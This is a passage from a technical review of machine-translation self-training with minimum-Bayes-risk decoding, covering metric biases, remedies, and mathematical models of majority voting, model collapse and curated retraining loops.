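Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 added examples containing wrong numbers or names, which they gave lower scores, but this helped only in part. Even with the largest penalty, MBR decoding with COMET still produced more mismatched numbers and names than MBR decoding with chrF++ in English to German. Beam search made fewer such errors than any of the MBR methods. In a self-training loop with an early version of COMET and sampled candidates, the chosen training data would therefore have contained more wrong numbers than the model's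 ordinary output.

The evidence for newer versions is mixed. *xCOMET* (2023) reports that the metric finds most localised errors in a stress test by its developers. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that a weakness with names remains. It compared a translation's score against a correct reference with its score against the same reference with different names. The translation scored higher against the reference with the wrong names in 27% of segments with xCOMET-XXL and 23% with MetricX-24-XXL. Where the fewest names changed, the figures were 38% and 30%. UniTE, an older metric, failed in 65% of segments.

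These percentages should be treated with caution because chrF rose by 43 points on average when the names in a reference were changed. It should have fallen, since the changed reference shares fewer characters with the translation. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered references, so they may have differed from the originals in more than their names. Kim and colleagues altered references rather than translations, and did not test numbers. Still, the result is relevant to MBR decoding, where candidates with wrong names serve as references for the others.

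Newer metrics therefore probably still penalize errors in names too little, but it is unclear whether they underpenalize wrong numbers as badly as early COMET did. Neither of the newer studies reports results for COMET22, the metric used in the Czech–Ukrainian and English–German loops.

*Penalizing Length* (2025) describes a different bias, in which QE scores vary systematically with translation length. It tests for this by comparing the scores of equally good translations of different lengths. Tracking average length after each round would show whether self-training was exploiting this bias.

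### What carries over to training

Guttmann and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the choice of metric affects self-training. They trained two English–Hausa models from the same baseline for one round each. They used COMET22 to choose the training translations for one model and AfriCOMET, a version of COMET built for African languages, for the other. The table shows the gains over the baseline on two test sets.

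| Metric | FLORES-200, COMET choices | FLORES-200, AfriCOMET choices | NTREX, COMET choices | NTREX, AfriCOMET choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +0.0151 | +0.0123 | +0.0156 | +0.0125 |
| AfriCOMET | +0.0223 | +0.0255 | +0.0246 | +0.0262 |
| BLEURT | +0.0152 | +0.0130 | +0.0195 | +0.0165 |
| CometKiwi | +0.0110 | +0.0041 | +0.0161 | +0.0099 |
| UniTE-DA | +0.0151 | +0.0101 | +0.0190 | +0.0115 |
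| chrF | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

Each model did best on the metric that had chosen its data, but both improved on every metric. The model trained on AfriCOMET's choices achieved about 80% of the other model's COMET gain, and the model trained on COMET's choices achieved 87% to 94% of the other's AfriCOMET gain. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to one metric. Because the two metrics are closely related, some of the shared gain could come from errors that both make. BLEU and chrF also rose, so these errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

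On BLEURT, the AfriCOMET-trained model achieved about 85% of the COMET-trained model's gain. On CometKiwi, which is more closely related to COMET22, it achieved only 37% of the COMET-trained model's gain on FLORES-200 and 61% on NTREX. Interference seems to have spread through the training data to metrics related to COMET22, though the effect was modest.

Training a model on a metric's choices may be safer than using the metric to choose the final output, because a model mostly learns what many examples have in common. It learns little from the metric's accidental errors, which differ from sentence to sentence. But if the metric consistently overrates a habit, such as adding plausible detail, that habit will appear in thousands of training examples. One round of training should therefore remove much of the random error and keep the systematic error. That would explain why BLEU often falls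 when a neural metric chooses the output but rises after training on the metric's choices, as in English–Hausa and in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

The same reasoning suggests that repeated rounds are riskier than a single round. The new candidates already show the learned habit, the metric rewards it again, and less real variation in quality remains to influence the choice. This is an inference, because the human ratings from Kovacs and colleagues cover choices that no model trained on, and the English–Hausa training stopped after one round. The closest evidence comes from Google's decoding test, where choosing with BLEURT no longer beat beam search after one round of training on BLEURT's choices, and from the third Czech–Ukrainian round, where COMET rose while most other metrics fell.

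### Remedies

**Cleaning the scores.** Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, try to remove the metric's errors before choosing. They put the scores into a table M, with a row for each candidate and a column for each reference, and standardise them. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, from the largest to the smallest:

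$$M = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

Here a_i and b_i are lists of weights for the candidates and the references, and s_i is the size of the pattern. The method keeps the first one, two or three patterns, discards the rest as noise and averages the rows as usual. With one pattern, this amounts to a weighted average in which references that follow the main pattern count for more.

The team tested the method on English–German output from M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters. Using BLEURT to choose among 256 candidates had raised BLEURT by 7.36 points and lowered BLEU by 1.38. Keeping one pattern reduced the BLEURT gain by 1.01 points and the BLEU loss by 0.56, and raised COMET by 0.11. With COMET as the utility metric and two patterns kept, the other neural metrics gained at most 0.13 points. SVD didn't help when BLEU was the utility metric, and with chrF the results depended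 on how many patterns were kept.

SVD does not handle well the errors that matter most in repeated self-training. It removes irregular scores from individual comparisons, but if a metric overrates a candidate against every reference, the excess raises the candidate's whole row of scores, and SVD tends to keep such simple patterns. Soetedjo and colleagues also had no human ratings and did no training, so it is unclear whether the small gains are improvements in translation.

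Combining several metrics has the best support, because human raters confirmed that it works for a single choice. It also acts before a bad translation enters the training data. The computation need not be prohibitive. Kovacs and colleagues got the same human score of 1.27 when QE metrics first cut the 128 candidates to 32 and reference-based metrics then chose among those. If the 32 serve as one another's references, each metric needs 1,024 comparisons per sentence instead of 16,384.

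Metrics that are combined need to have different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tried combining xCOMET with its QE counterpart to catch wrong names. Averaging the two scores could not help, because the QE score is the same whichever reference is used. Taking the lower of the two reduced the failures, but mostly by ignoring the reference. Using every good metric to choose outputs also leaves none for evaluation, so at least one family of metrics should probably be reserved for that.

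No experiment here tested using a different metric each round. Alternating metrics could keep a habit favored by only one of them from growing with each round, and in English–Hausa either metric would have supplied a useful first round. But a weakness shared by both metrics would survive, and training with the second would have to undo habits the model had already learned from the first. Combining metrics within each round looks safer, because each can lower a bad translation's score before the model trains on it. Alternating makes more sense when there isn't enough computation to run several metrics at once.

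Guttmann and colleagues' rule of stopping on held-out metrics takes little compute, and going back to the previous model undoes the last bad round. But the rule can't improve the choice of outputs, and the human ratings show that a metric related to the one used for choosing may keep rising after quality has stopped improving. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserved one version of CometKiwi for choosing and judged the results with five other metrics, plus human evaluation in one language pair, though one of the five, xCOMET, is related to CometKiwi.

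A word-overlap metric such as chrF is a useful addition if small drops don't end the loop. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, translations that human raters preferred to greedy output scored up to 2 chrF points lower than that output. Translations chosen with MetricX, which brought no benefit, scored about 7 points lower. A large drop in chrF is therefore a better warning sign than a small one, though one study can't establish a reliable threshold.

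Human raters can find problems that all the metrics miss, but small samples may not show whether a round of self-training helped. With 400 segments per language pair, the best combined method's advantage was significant in only two of the six pairs, although it was clear when all six were pooled. Later rounds usually bring smaller changes than that.

Checking for particular errors takes less work. Amrhein and Sennrich used a program to compare the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and it raised false alarms for only about 3% of numbers. The false-alarm rate was similar for all the utility metrics they checked, so a rise in mismatches from one round to the next would probably reflect a real increase in errors. Names are harder to check because their spelling can change between languages, but a person could review just the sentences where a name differs from the previous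 round's translation.

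## What mathematical models of the loop predict

Simple mathematical models of MBR self-training predict that the first round brings most of the gain and that later rounds mainly reinforce the first round's choices, including the wrong ones. Most published theory covers related loops, such as training on unselected output or training against a fixed outside score. How well each result applies depends on two features of MBR self-training: the references come from the model itself, and the metric adds outside information.

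### Majority voting

Suppose a sentence has two possible translations, one correct and one wrong, and the metric scores a pair of candidates 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. A candidate's average score is then the share of candidates identical to it, so MBR decoding becomes a majority vote. The table shows how often the correct translation wins.

| Candidates | Correct rendering has probability 0.6 | Probability 0.52 | Probability 0.4 |
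|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 54% | 32% |
| 51 | 93% | 61% | 7% |
| 255 | 99.9% | 74% | 0.1% |

If the model perfectly learns the translation that wins the vote, it will produce only that translation for the sentence. After one round with many candidates, it will therefore always be right on the sentence where the correct translation had probability 0.6 and always wrong on the sentence where the correct translation had probability 0.4. In round two, all the candidates for each sentence are identical, so the vote changes nothing.

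Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions without known answers, usually by rewarding the answers that agree with its own majority. If the correct answer has probability ρ and the model draws m samples, then

$$P(\text{wrong majority}) \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2} \quad \text{if } \rho > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

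and for ρ below ½ the probability of a wrong majority is at least 1 minus the same term. More samples make the vote more stable, but they can't correct a model that prefers the wrong answer. Nor can the model detect the problem by itself, because a wrong majority can be just as decisive as a right one.

In a simple mathematical model, each of 100 sentences has one correct and one incorrect rendering. The translation model gives the correct one probability 0.6 for 70 sentences and 0.4 for the other 30, so random sampling gets 54 right on average. After one round of self-training, if it learns the chosen outputs well, the translation model gets 70 right, and further rounds don't change that. Greedy decoding from the original translation model also gets 70 right, because it always picks the more probable rendering, so self-training gives no improvement over it. The gains over beam search in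 the translation experiments must come from something the mathematical model leaves out.

Learning in small steps leads to the same end point. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that majority-vote training converges to the initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority and every update makes it more probable. If each update ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a constant that depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With a constant of 2.7, a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80 after one update and 0.92 after two, whether or not the answer is correct.

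### Graded metrics

When the metric gives credit for near matches, minimum-Bayes-risk decoding can choose a translation that isn't the most probable one. Suppose a wrong translation A has probability 0.4, and two correct paraphrases, B and C, have 0.3 each. With an exact-match metric, decoding selects A. But suppose the metric scores B and C 0.9 against each other and 0.5 against A. With many candidates, A's average score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, while B and C each average 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Both correct paraphrases beat A because each gets credit for its similarity to the other.

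The outside information enters here through the metric, which learned from human ratings which differences matter. The translation model may not have learned this. The same arithmetic can also favor an error, as in the earlier example where the correct candidate lost to two with the wrong name.

A graded metric helps the first vote, but it doesn't give later rounds a fresh chance on the same sentence. Let training move a share a of the probability to the winner w. The winner's lead over another translation h then becomes

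$$\text{new lead} = (1-a) \times \text{old lead} + a\,\big(1 - u(h,w)\big)$$

If no translation scores higher against w than w itself does, the second term is never negative, so the winner keeps winning. In the example, moving halfway to B raises its lead over A from 0.07 to 0.285. A second round would pick B again and finish the learning that the first began. If the wrong translation had won the first vote, its lead would have grown in the same way.

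Beam search candidates, as in the Czech–Ukrainian and English–German loops, break another assumption of the voting model because each translation appears only once on the list, however probable it is. Under an exact-match metric, all 50 would tie. Agreement among beam search candidates depends on how similar they are and on which ones the search keeps, and only indirectly on their probability.

### Few candidates and partial learning

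With few candidates, chance can decide a close vote, and training then makes the result hard to reverse. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out how often this happens when a model updates after every small group of samples. When each answer has its own adjustable score and two answers start close together,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\bar{\sigma}\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

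The gap is the difference between the two answers' scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Here η is the size of the learning step, σ̄ measures the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making the steps a quarter as large halves the effect of the noise, so the initial leader is more likely to win when learning is slow. In one simulated question with eight samples per update, the initial runner-up won 30% of the time.

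Luck can save a correct minority translation in this way or eliminate a correct one that was leading. The outcome seems permanent. Hwang and colleagues trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and called a question decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner in any of 1,792 decided questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a name to the period in which a wrong majority can still eliminate the correct answer.

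Chance matters less in MBR self-training with 256 candidates, except in near-ties. A loop could train less on sentences where the winner's lead is small. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, making more cautious updates where the vote was split, and matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. Cautious updates of this kind reduce the damage from unlucky votes, but not from a large majority that is wrong.

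### How training on one sentence changes others

The models so far treat each sentence separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one sentence can correct or spoil the translation of another. He and colleagues trained a model on six mathematics problems for which it mostly rewarded its own wrong answers, and it still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. The reward was the model's confidence in its answer rather than a majority vote, but both tend to amplify what the model already prefers. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time with this reward, only three changed between right and wrong.

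Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why such transfer can help. Each update adds up the pushes from a batch of questions. If 10,000 questions each push the model one unit in a useful direction and one unit in a random direction, the useful pushes add up to 10,000 and the random ones to about 100. Wrong votes therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. If they share a direction, their sum grows as fast as the useful sum, and a larger batch doesn't help.

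To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the directions in which flawed and correct rewards would push a model during training. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made it negative. Rewards from majority voting gave a cosine of 0.997. Those from a learned reward model, the closest counterpart here to a translation metric, gave 0.982, a small but measurable deviation.

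After 20 updates with majority-vote rewards, the majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard problems where it was initially wrong. The model had not trained on any of the 66. Resampling alone would produce about a third as many of these changes. The majority answer became wrong on only 4.4% of the problems where it was initially correct.

In MBR self-training, a first round can therefore fix translations that are unrecoverable under the voting model, because the translation model learns from sentences where the vote was right. The cancelling of errors also supports the earlier argument that training on a metric's choices removes much of the metric's random error but keeps its consistent preferences. Reusing the same sentences may make the remaining errors worse. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-voting errors accumulated slightly faster than random errors would over the nine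 updates they tracked, and they expect a larger problem when a model keeps returning to the same questions.

Shared weights also explain how quality can fall, which the voting model doesn't allow. He et al. trained a small language model on about 17,000 problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it kept pace with a model trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy dropped, even as its answers to the same problem agreed with each other more and more often. Tuning delayed the decline until about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data, but did not prevent it.

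### Choosing by an outside score

At the opposite extreme, the choice depends only on an outside score, assumed to be perfect, and not on the model's votes. Suppose the quality of a sentence's candidates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of four candidates is then on average 1.03 above the mean, and the chosen translations have a standard deviation of about 0.70. If the trained model reproduces that mean and spread and its new candidates are again normally distributed, the average gain and the spread of the chosen translations in round two are both about 0.70 times what they were in round one.

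| Round | Spread before choosing | Gain | Total gain | Total without the normal assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 2.61 | 2.83 |

The gains shrink by 30% each round, and the total approaches 1.03 / (1 − 0.70), or about 3.4.

This limit comes partly from the assumption that every new distribution is normal. If the model instead learns the exact distribution of the chosen translations, two rounds of choosing the best of four amount to choosing the best of 16 from the original model, and three rounds to the best of 64. The last column shows the result, which has no upper limit if the starting distribution is normal, though it grows ever more slowly. A single round with more candidates could then do everything that extra rounds do, and the loop could never find a translation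 that the original model had no chance of producing.

Both versions also assume that the model learns the spread of good translations, not just one translation per sentence. If it memorises the chosen translation, the spread falls to zero and the second round brings no improvement, as in the voting model. If the score contains errors, as in the earlier example of an unreliable metric, the real gains are smaller and shrink faster.

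A larger set of candidates reduces the variation faster. With the best of 50, the first gain is 2.25, and each later gain is a little under half of the one before. In Czech–Ukrainian, which also used 50 candidates, the second COMET gain on WMT22 was a quarter of the first, and the third gain was one-third of the second. The comparison is loose, since beam search doesn't draw candidates at random, but the gains seem to have shrunk faster than the model predicts, perhaps because the first round also cleaned up mismatched sentence pairs.

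In contrast, the smaller instruction-following model's gains on AlpacaEval grew over three rounds, which is inconsistent with both simple mathematical models. Partial learning is a likely reason, because if one round moves the language model only part of the way, some of that round's gain is left for the next. The language model also had new prompts in every round.

### Model collapse without selection

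Without selection, repeated training on a model's own outputs makes the model worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The model first loses rare outputs and later converges on a narrow range that bears little resemblance to the original data. They name three causes: each round uses a finite number of samples, the model can't represent every distribution, and training doesn't find the best fit.

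Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse. An output that doesn't appear in one round's sample has probability zero in the next and can't return. Eventually only one output remains, and the chance that a given output survives equals its original probability. In the two-rendering example, the correct rendering, with probability 0.6, would survive 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% under a large majority vote. Average quality wouldn't change, but variety would disappear.

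Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a normal distribution is refitted each round to a fixed number of its own samples, its variance goes to zero and its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They also fine-tuned a small language model for several generations on its own beam search continuations of real text. Without original data, its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose by 20 to 28 points from about 34. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

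Like MBR self-training, that test uses real inputs and machine-made outputs, but it has no selection step. The closest counterpart in translation is Google's control model, which got slightly worse after one round of training on its own beam search output. MBR self-training meets the conditions for losing variety. It could also lose quality if selection doesn't make up for the damage from training on the model's own output.

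### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, show that a loop can avoid runaway error by adding generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. In their linear regression model, the error after n rounds of fitting, counting the first fit to real data, is

$$\text{replacing: } c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } c \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

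where c is the error of the model fitted to real data alone. After ten rounds the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation, which can never exceed about 1.64c. Small language models trained from scratch on children's stories behaved similarly. Their error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones and did not rise when the stories accumulated. Image models still got slowly worse with accumulation.

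The Czech–Ukrainian loop was closer to replacement, since the most recently selected outputs replaced the human translations. But training continued from earlier weights, whereas the theory assumes the model is refit from scratch, so the model could retain some of what it had learned from the human translations.

A more basic difference is that the proof assumes random errors that average out to zero, while a metric with a consistent bias adds roughly the same error every round. Putting a constant error b into Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula gives a total of b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but has no upper limit. Keeping old data would therefore slow the drift without stopping it. In practice, the drift should end once the model produces the outputs the metric scores highest, a limit the linear formula doesn't include.

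Later papers have refined the conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data vanishes, but it also constructs cases outside its assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives an exact condition for normal distributions when each round adds new real data that nobody can tell from generated data. The condition uses a product for each round, which is the real share of the new batch times the batch's share of all the data so far. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit.

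Any fixed share of real data above zero meets that condition. With batches of equal size, a share that shrinks like 1/log t in round t also meets it, but one that shrinks like 1/√t does not. These results apply to endless loops, whereas translation experiments stop after two or three rounds, so the speed of convergence is more relevant in practice. The estimated mean converges at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each new batch is generated, but convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches one.

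*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of purely real data, and finds that collapse persists unless the generated share vanishes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead ask whether the error stays bounded. Both results can hold, though they seem to conflict, because a model can be permanently worse than one trained on real data without getting worse every round. Earlier work guaranteed stability by requiring a minimum share of real data, and *Position* (2025) adds that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

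All these results treat the real data as the ideal, so moving away from it counts as error. In MBR self-training, that movement could improve the model, because the chosen translations may be better than the human ones they replace.

### When a fixed preference guides the loop

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, add selection to the theory. In each round the model produces K samples, and a selector picks one, favouring those with a higher reward r. If the next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly, then

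$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r₊ₘₐₓ, written r_* in the formula, is the highest reward the original model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of e^r, which vanishes as the model concentrates on its top-scoring outputs. This puts the best-of-four calculation on firmer ground, since it doesn't need a normal distribution. The loop levels off at outputs the original model could already produce, and never gets worse by the selector's own standard.

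In their image experiments, retraining shifted the model's output toward images the selector scored highly. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, a model that had generated ten kinds of image produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the mix still became uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. In that second experiment, adding two real images for every selected one kept the classes roughly balanced.

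Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift when every round mixes in reference data, but only if the selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. That is 2% for 50 candidates and about 0.4% for 256. Loops that train entirely or mostly on their own selected outputs far exceed this share, so the guarantee does not cover them.

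QE reranking and ReST fit the theory's central assumption well, since their metric scores a translation the same way in every round. The theory predicts the rise in reward over two rounds of ReST. It does not cover whether the reward measures quality, which is where the human raters disagreed.

MBR decoding breaks the assumption that scoring stays fixed, because a candidate's score depends on the model's other candidates, which change as the model does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies preferences that change along with the model and identifies drifting preferences and loss of diversity as the main risks. MBR self-training should be prone to both, since every round makes the previous winner a more common reference. Keeping the original model's candidates as references in later rounds could anchor the scores. Selection could then draw on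 new and better candidates while the standard stayed fixed, though scoring against the old references might undervalue improvements that none of them contain.

The metric stays fixed, and perhaps the closest theory to that part of the loop comes from Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who add an outside verifier to repeated linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Filtering by the verifier can improve the model in the short run, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's own estimate of the answer, which they call its "knowledge center". If the translations COMET scores highest differ from those a human translator would prefer, early rounds could improve the model by both standards and later rounds by COMET's alone. The third Czech–Ukrainian round would fit that pattern.

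Real data may not protect against a badly wrong selector. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tests deliberately harmful selection and finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't prevent the damage. A translation metric isn't designed to do harm, so this is a worst case.

A reward also does not guarantee steady progress when learning is imperfect. In the mathematical reasoning experiments of *Spend Wisely* (2025), loops that used the same amount of reward-filtered data every round first improved and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round, for instance by doubling it, generally gave smoother progress, though some of those runs also declined after very long training. The translation loops reused the same sentences every round, so they resemble the loops with a constant amount of data.

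### The gap between generating and verifying

A loop can learn only as much as its selector can recognise. The 2024 study *Mind the Gap*, by Yuda Song and colleagues (a different work from the 2025 paper of that name on diversity), calls this limit the generation–verification gap:

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{selected outputs}) - J(\text{ordinary outputs})$$

J is the true average quality, so the gap is the selection gain a perfect judge would measure. The study's models judged their own answers, so its numbers don't transfer directly to translation scored by an outside metric.

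On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, which suggests they had lost some rare correct answers. The gap closed after one round when the model scored its answers by the probability it gave to the label "correct", and more slowly when the model reasoned before judging.

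Factual questions had almost no gap. The largest model answered 41% correctly, but selecting among its answers added less than one percentage point, probably because a model that lacks a fact can't identify the correct answer either. Translation contains both kinds of problem. A metric can often distinguish a clumsy sentence from a smooth one, but detecting a misspelt name or a wrong technical term is more like answering a factual question. If so, repeated rounds would continue to improve style long after they stopped correcting factual errors.

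An outside metric could make the gap last longer, since it may detect errors that the translation model can't, but it doesn't improve as the model does. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose remaining errors are harder to spot. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights votes by verification with outside tools, which changed the majority answer on some questions. Most translation errors can't be checked this way, apart from a few kinds such as mismatched numbers.

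The gap also helps to separate a bad choice from bad learning. If ε is the difference between the selected outputs' quality and that of the model trained on them, then

$$J(\text{new model}) - J(\text{old model}) \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon$$

In Google's second QE round, selection beat beam search by 0.50 COMET20 points on the test set, but the trained model's score fell by 1.57. ε was therefore at least 2.07, so the larger problem was in the training step or in a difference between the test sentences and the 30,000 reused ones. For the model trained on MBR choices, selection scored below beam search on COMET20, so a second round would not have raised that score even if the model had learned the selected outputs perfectly.
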